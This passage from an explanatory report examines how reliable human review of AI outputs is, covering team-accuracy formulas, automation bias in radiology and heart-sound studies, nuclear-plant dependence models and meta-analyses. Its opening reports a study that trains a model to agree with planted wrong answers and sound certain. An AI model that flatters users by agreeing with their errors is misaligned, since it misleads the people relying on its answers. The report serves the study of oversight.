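Ratings that reward agreement might also damage an assistant's calibration on questions where the user has expressed no opinion. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* with the small open model Qwen3-8B. Sahoo rewarded one copy for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain, and trained another on trivia questions with correct answers.

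All the models then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after the trivia training and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The differences between the sycophantic model and the other two were not statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41), so "collapse" is much too strong a word. But the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy training leaves calibration unharmed, because Qwen3-8B tended to correct the planted errors before training, and the training may have been too weak to change it much.

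Sahoo then adjusted each model's confidence using 200 questions with known answers. On the other 800 questions, the calibration error fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the trivia model and 0.060 for the original. The sycophantic model was then better calibrated than the original had been before adjustment. But this method requires correct answers. A developer who used a hurried team's reviewed file instead would fit the assistant's confidence to the team's mistakes.

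### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Hospitals and other organisations often retrain prediction models on what happened after each prediction. This data can have the same problems even when the outcome, such as a patient's collapse, doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. A useful warning leads people to act, and their action can change the outcome.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of deteriorating without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents two-thirds of these cases. The results depend on how many warnings the staff act on:

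| Warnings acted on | Patients who deteriorate | How the model appears |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | Overconfident by 20 points |
| Half | 20% | Overconfident by 10 points |
| None | 30% | Perfectly calibrated |

The model appears best calibrated when staff act on none of its warnings. If staff act on fewer warnings during a busy month, more patients will come to harm, and the model will seem better calibrated because more of the harm it predicted occurs.

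Retraining can then make a good model dangerous. If the hospital uses records from a period when staff acted on every warning, the new model learns that patients like these deteriorate only 10% of the time. If it issues warnings only when the predicted risk is above 20%, it will stop flagging these patients. Without a warning, staff won't give them the extra treatment, and 30% of them will deteriorate.

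Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it was. When a call to a child welfare hotline gets a high risk score, the score can prompt an investigation, which can help lead to the child's removal from the home. The removal then seems to confirm the score.

To retrain safely, an organisation needs to record what staff did after each prediction and when, then try to estimate what would have happened without the action. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones isn't enough, because staff tend to treat the patients who look sickest. Randomly choosing whether to show a warning would solve this, but it would be hard to justify for patients at high risk. It may be acceptable for borderline cases, where doctors don't know whether a warning helps. The organisation could instead train the model on something that staff can't yet have changed, such as a blood sample taken at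 the moment of the warning.

### Getting better labels

The most direct remedy for a contaminated file is to have someone independently check a random sample of outputs, including approved ones. That person must have enough time and must not see the assistant's answer or the reviewer's decision. In the first example, a sample of 400 statements would estimate the true accuracy of 80% to within about four points, which is easily enough to distinguish it from the 90% in the file. Checking several confidence levels requires a sample of about that size at each level.

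Statistical methods can combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set from an AI. But these methods can't correct systematic errors in the human labels, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points out. A limited budget is therefore better spent on a few careful labels than on many hurried ones.

Organisations should also record whether anyone really reviewed each case. Suppose the reviewers in the first example caught half the errors because they opened only half the statements, chosen at random, and judged all of those correctly. They would have found 100 errors in 500 statements. An auditor who left out the unopened statements would get the correct figure of 80%, while one who counted them as approved would get 90%. If the reviewers had instead opened the statements that looked most doubtful, leaving out the rest would make the assistant seem worse than it is, so the record doesn't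 replace a random sample. It also can't reveal errors that reviewers missed in the statements they opened.

Planted errors can help with those. If an organisation knows how often reviewers catch planted errors and how often they overturn right answers, it can estimate the assistant's true error rate:

error rate = (share of all outputs overturned − share of right outputs overturned) ÷ (share of errors caught − share of right outputs overturned)

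In the first example, reviewers overturn 10% of all outputs, catch 50% of errors and overturn no right answers, so the estimated error rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors because these are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate falls to 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends giving raters realistic time limits, paying them in a way that doesn't penalise careful work, and reviewing unusually fast ratings. It also recommends letting raters answer "unsure", which keeps some guesses out of the training data as long as nobody loses pay for choosing it. Developers could also log workload and breaks so that researchers could test whether tired raters share a bias.

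## How reliable the human and the AI are together

An organisation can work out whether its reviewers make decisions more accurate once it knows how often they catch errors and how often they overturn correct answers.

### When review helps

Suppose an operator reviews an AI's yes-or-no answers. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *o* the share of those right answers that the operator overturns, and *c* the share of the AI's errors that the operator catches. Rejecting a "yes" means answering "no", so every error the operator catches becomes a right answer. Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is then:

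team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and an operator catches 40% of its errors but overturns 5% of its right answers, the operator keeps 85.5 right answers out of 100 and adds 4 by catching errors. The team is then right 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

Review raises accuracy only if the operator adds more right answers than they remove, which means (1 − a)c must be greater than ao. Rearranged:

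c ÷ o > a ÷ (1 − a)

| AI's accuracy | c must be more than this many times o | Most right answers an operator who catches half the errors can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 92.3% | 12 | 4.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The face-matching system that Hua and colleagues simulated was 92.3% accurate, and the people using it ended up less accurate than the system alone.

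An organisation that buys a better AI can therefore find that human review now lowers accuracy. The operator above, with *c* at 40% and *o* at 5%, raises accuracy from 80% to 84% when reviewing a weaker AI, but lowers it from 95% to about 92% when reviewing a better one.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If accepting an error does ten times as much harm as overturning a right answer, the required ratio is ten times smaller, so at 95% accuracy it falls from 19 to 1.9. This is a good reason to keep people reviewing very accurate systems when errors are dangerous. The formula overestimates the benefit of review when there are more than two possible answers, because an operator can spot an error and replace it with another wrong answer. *c* should then count only the errors the operator corrects.

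### How pressure moves the two rates

Different pressures change *c* and *o* in different ways. The figures here are invented:

| Operator | c | o | Team accuracy, AI 80% right | Team accuracy, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular pressure | 40% | 5% | 84% | 89.5% |
| Has too little time to find errors | 20% | 5% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Needs permission to disagree | 20% | 2.5% | 82% | 89.75% |
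| Must show the manager some corrections | 80% | 10% | 88% | 89% |

Pressure to agree with the AI moves the team's accuracy towards the AI's own. If the operator never overrides an AI that is 80% accurate, the team is also 80% accurate. A permission rule or a target for matching the AI's predictions therefore lowers accuracy where the operator's review was improving it, but raises accuracy slightly where the review was reducing it. Pressure to find mistakes has the opposite effect.

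In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, described earlier, pay and feedback raised the ratio of *c* to *o* from 1.6 to 5.4. The 30-second limit seems to have lowered the ratio from 1.3 to 0.8, although timeouts may account for some of that fall, and the fall could be due to chance.

Hossain and colleagues' fuller approval requests led people to refuse more forbidden actions but also more legitimate ones. People remained about 5.5 times as likely to refuse a forbidden action as a legitimate one. If more than about 84% of an agent's requests were legitimate, the fuller requests would therefore reduce the number of correct decisions. They would still be worth using if a forbidden action usually does much more harm than a needless refusal.

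### Why two safeguards don't multiply

An AI and its operator are often wrong on the same cases, because a case that is hard for the AI is often hard for people too, and because seeing the AI's wrong answer can influence the operator. If each is wrong 10% of the time when working alone, both would be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors were independent, but the actual share is likely to be higher.

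*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the second effect might be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

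| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, someone who copied every one would have scored 70%. By the formula, the very experienced radiologists scored about 71%, barely better than copying, and the inexperienced ones scored about 62%, roughly 8 points worse than copying.

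Part of the gap between the columns comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the table doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones did. As Sánchez points out, the AI's error rate was also far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and no patient depended on the readings. Still, the results suggest that an expert's errors are not independent of the AI's.

### What engineers assume about checkers

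Engineers who assess nuclear power plants faced this problem decades ago, when people checked other people's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of two valves that a worker has to reopen after maintenance. The worker forgets each valve once in 100 times, and the plant is safe if either one is open. If the valves are side by side and forgetting one means forgetting the other, both stay shut once in 100 times, rather than the once in 10,000 calculated by treating the two errors as independent.

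The final handbook, published in 1983, has five formulas for how likely a second task is to fail after the first one has. In these formulas, *k* is the chance that the second task would fail anyway.

| Dependence | Chance of failure | If k is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 23% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

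A checker who misses 10% of errors alone would therefore miss 55% under high dependence. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 5.5% of all cases would end in an undetected error instead of 1%.

A supervisor can miss most of a reliable subordinate's mistakes. Swain and Guttmann estimated that operators forget a single spoken instruction about once in 1,000 times. When they do, the supervisor wrongly believes the job is done about 90% of the time, because operators forget so rarely that supervisors seldom check. Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming that the supervisor catches no errors in such cases. People might also seldom check an AI that is nearly always right, and so miss its mistakes.

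These numbers have less scientific support than they appear to. The handbook's error rates came from a mixture of plant records, simulators, military and industrial data, laboratory tasks and expert opinion. The dependence levels have even less support. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 50% for the handbook's "high" level. Each estimate was based on only one or two occasions when a student failed at both actions.

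The formulas also may not suit AI advice. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain that Swain and Guttmann were modelling small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches. For larger tasks, Whaley and Kelly think dependence comes from a mistaken picture of the situation that carries over from one decision to the next. New information can break this dependence unless the operator explains the information away. They also distinguish a slip, which doesn't make a second error more likely, from a misunderstanding, which does. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

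This account seems to fit AI better than any fixed percentage does. An AI's fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis might give the operator a false picture of the case, while a misspelled name in its output doesn't. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment likewise caught most misspelled or invented values but missed most errors that they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules.

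### Measuring dependence on an AI

The handbook's formulas are still useful as a way to express results. All five have the form *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*, where *d* is the degree of dependence. If we know how often people fail on the same cases with and without the AI's wrong answer, we can calculate it:

d = (failure rate after the AI's error − failure rate alone) ÷ (1 − failure rate alone)

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' examinations of brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Sánchez describes another comparison, in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The eardrum study by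 Hedman and colleagues also allows this comparison.

| Readers | Failed alone | Failed after the AI's error | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms, very experienced | 37% | 37% | 0% |
| Aneurysms, moderately experienced | 40% | 53% | 22% |
| Eardrums, doctors and students | 59% | 75% | 40% |
| Breast screening | 29% | 61% | 45% |
| Aneurysms, inexperienced | 37% | 77% | 63% |

The aneurysm rows use a strict test, counting a reader as having "failed" for giving the scan anything other than the lowest rating for suspicion, and each row rests on only 30 ratings. But the failure rates vary so widely that any single figure for "human review" is hard to defend. The very experienced aneurysm readers gave the lowest rating just as often with the AI's false findings as without them, while the inexperienced readers lost most of their independent judgment.

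The breast-screening result is also worrying because the lack of a mark on the image seems to have been enough to mislead operators, even though the AI gave no wrong advice on the cancers it missed. An operator who checks only what the AI flags has a *c* of zero for everything the AI overlooks.

### When the AI gradually fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI once it starts making more mistakes. The 48 participants were 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They were told beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests.

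In fact the researchers had edited the advice. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The other half answered first and could revise after seeing the advice. The researchers expected this second group to be better at catching errors.

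Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Random guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The difference between the groups varied significantly across the blocks (p = 0.037), but 24 people per group and ten recordings per block are too few to conclude that answering first does harm. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who answered first over-relied less on the AI under time pressure, so the technique's effect may depend on the task.

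Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

The results for the people who answered first suggest why. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell before their trust in the AI did. They seem to have taken the growing disagreement as a sign that they were doing badly themselves. They had some reason to think so, since they had just heard that the AI was 96% accurate and nobody told them which answers were right.

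The formula also gives a range for how many of the AI's right answers participants overturned in the first block, when the AI was working well. The AI was 90% accurate but the team was only 81% accurate, so participants must have overturned nearly 10% of its right answers even if they caught none of its errors, and about 21% if they caught them all. The same people who overrode the AI too rarely when it was broken therefore overrode it too often when it was working well.

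A real malfunction might develop more slowly, or come and go, and a doctor would normally have the patient in the room. The AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline in the final answers, although the accuracy of the first answers stayed steady, which is evidence against that. No one faced a deadline, and Schlicker and colleagues expect time pressure and competing demands to make oversight even harder.

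### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues point out that human oversight could count as successful if the team does better than the AI alone, or if it does no worse than the person alone. A team often meets one standard but not the other. In the first block of their experiment, the team did worse than the AI. In the later blocks, it did better than the AI but worse than people working without AI.

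*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used the same design, and the AI was equally accurate on each. Sánchez reports the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI? | No worse than the person? |
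|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | No | Yes |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | No | Yes |
| Heart sounds, last block | Above 58% | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

A team whose accuracy falls between the person's and the AI's does better than the less accurate of the two would alone, but worse than the more accurate one.

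The right standard for judging the team depends on what would happen without it. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, GPT-4 alone, which scored 92%, isn't an available alternative, so doctors using GPT-4 should be compared with doctors working without it. In the trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If a company could let the AI decide routine cases alone, it should also compare the team with the AI, because it may be paying reviewers who make the decisions worse.

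Studies often don't report how the AI performs alone. Strong and colleagues found 67 studies of medical diagnosis that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported the AI's results alone. Some very good evidence has the same gap. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. The trial is a clear success by the second standard, but it doesn't show whether the AI would have done better or worse alone.

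### What hundreds of experiments show

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, to compare results measured on different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The second comparison varied with the task:

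| Experiments | Team compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

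They also suggest that people who are better at a task are better at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits the results for birds and hotel reviews. A simpler reason, from the formula, is that a less accurate AI leaves people more errors to catch and fewer right answers to wrongly overrule.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and Recchia and colleagues note that the average loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, the team again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (−0.35).

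Teams improved more over people alone when the AI was better at the task than the person, which happened mostly in decision tasks. On creative tasks, people and AI performed about equally well alone. Teams that divided the work between person and AI did better by both standards. This supports the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues gave in 2024, when they had only three experiments with divided work. The evidence is still correlational, and tasks that are easy to divide may suit teams for other reasons.

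AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Some of the 1,955 results are therefore likely to be wrong, but the errors would have to be heavily skewed in one direction to produce this pattern. A bigger limitation is that results differ enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or office.

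The experiments may also underestimate what experienced teams can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session and never found out which were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback.

When people received both AI explanations and feedback, the team tended to do better than either the human or the AI alone (0.30), though the estimate is uncertain. When they received explanations without feedback, the team did clearly worse than the better of the two (−0.31). A plausible reason is that explanations help people only once they have learned which ones accompany wrong answers. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so Berger and colleagues do not claim that it caused the difference.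 Many operators, like the hotline workers, would not get quick feedback.

The 2024 analysis did not test deadlines, penalties or pressure from superiors as possible causes of the differences. The averages therefore describe people working mostly in calm experimental conditions.

### Losing the unaided skill

An operator's ability to catch errors may also decline over time, as Bainbridge warned. The most direct evidence of this with AI comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews.

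Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. Researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total, by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

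Nobody randomised the AI's introduction, and the patients examined without it afterwards may have differed from those examined before. Seasonal changes could also have affected the results over such short periods. Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have got used to waiting for the highlights, a habit that could be easier to reverse. The study is therefore weak evidence of lasting damage, though it is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance.

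The AI may be worth using even if the effect is real. In a separate trial of 685 patients, a similar tool raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital's detection rate rose by 14.4 points with the AI and fell by 6 points without it, its overall rate would be higher than before it adopted the AI as long as it used the AI in more than about 29% of examinations, though patients examined without it would still be worse off. The 14.4 and 6 point figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough guide.

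Loss of skill also complicates the second standard of success. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced, and now find them in 25% with it and 22% without it. The AI helps compared with what the same doctors can do alone today, but introducing it has made their results worse than before. An organisation can detect this decline only if it measured unaided performance before introducing the AI.

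Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors judge each case before seeing the AI's answer might preserve their skills, even though it didn't improve accuracy in the experiment. It would take more time, so it's likely to be one of the first things a busy department drops.

### Combining judgments made separately

An organisation can have a person and an AI judge each case separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule, instead of asking the person to review the AI's answer. The person never sees the AI's answer, so it can't influence them. Berger and colleagues say that the combined answers are often better than those of either the person or the AI alone, and that this is much less common when people interact with the AI.

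A human and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone if the team knows whose answer to use in each case. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on the half of cases where its confidence is high and 81% of the time on the half where it is low, while a person is right 85% of the time on both halves. A team that uses the AI's answers on the high-confidence half and the person's on the other half is right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone and 85% for the person alone.

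This works only if the AI's stated confidence separates the two halves. If someone smooths the AI's reports so that every answer carries 90% confidence, the rule no longer provides a way to choose when to use the person's answer. The best remaining option is to follow the AI every time, and accuracy falls back to 90%.

Pressure on the person can also make the rule less accurate than the AI alone, even though the AI can't influence them. If a deadline lowers the person's accuracy from 85% to 78%, the rule's accuracy falls to 88.5%, which is below the AI's. The organisation would need a different rule for busy periods, or would have to give people enough time on the doubtful cases. It could free up that time because the rule never uses the person's answer on the other half.

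A fixed rule also doesn't protect against a failing AI. In the heart-sound experiment, a rule to follow the AI, based on its 96% accuracy in testing, would still have applied when its accuracy fell to 0%. But a malfunction is easier to detect when the person and the AI judge each case separately. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, they will disagree in 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree in half of them. Someone comparing the two sets of answers across a whole hospital could notice this increase within days, without knowing which answers were right.

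The disagreement rate alone doesn't show whether the human or the AI got worse. If the AI stays at 90% accuracy and a hurried person drops to 60%, they will disagree 42% of the time, which could look much like a faulty AI. To find out, the organisation has to have someone who isn't under the same deadline carefully check a sample of the disputed cases.
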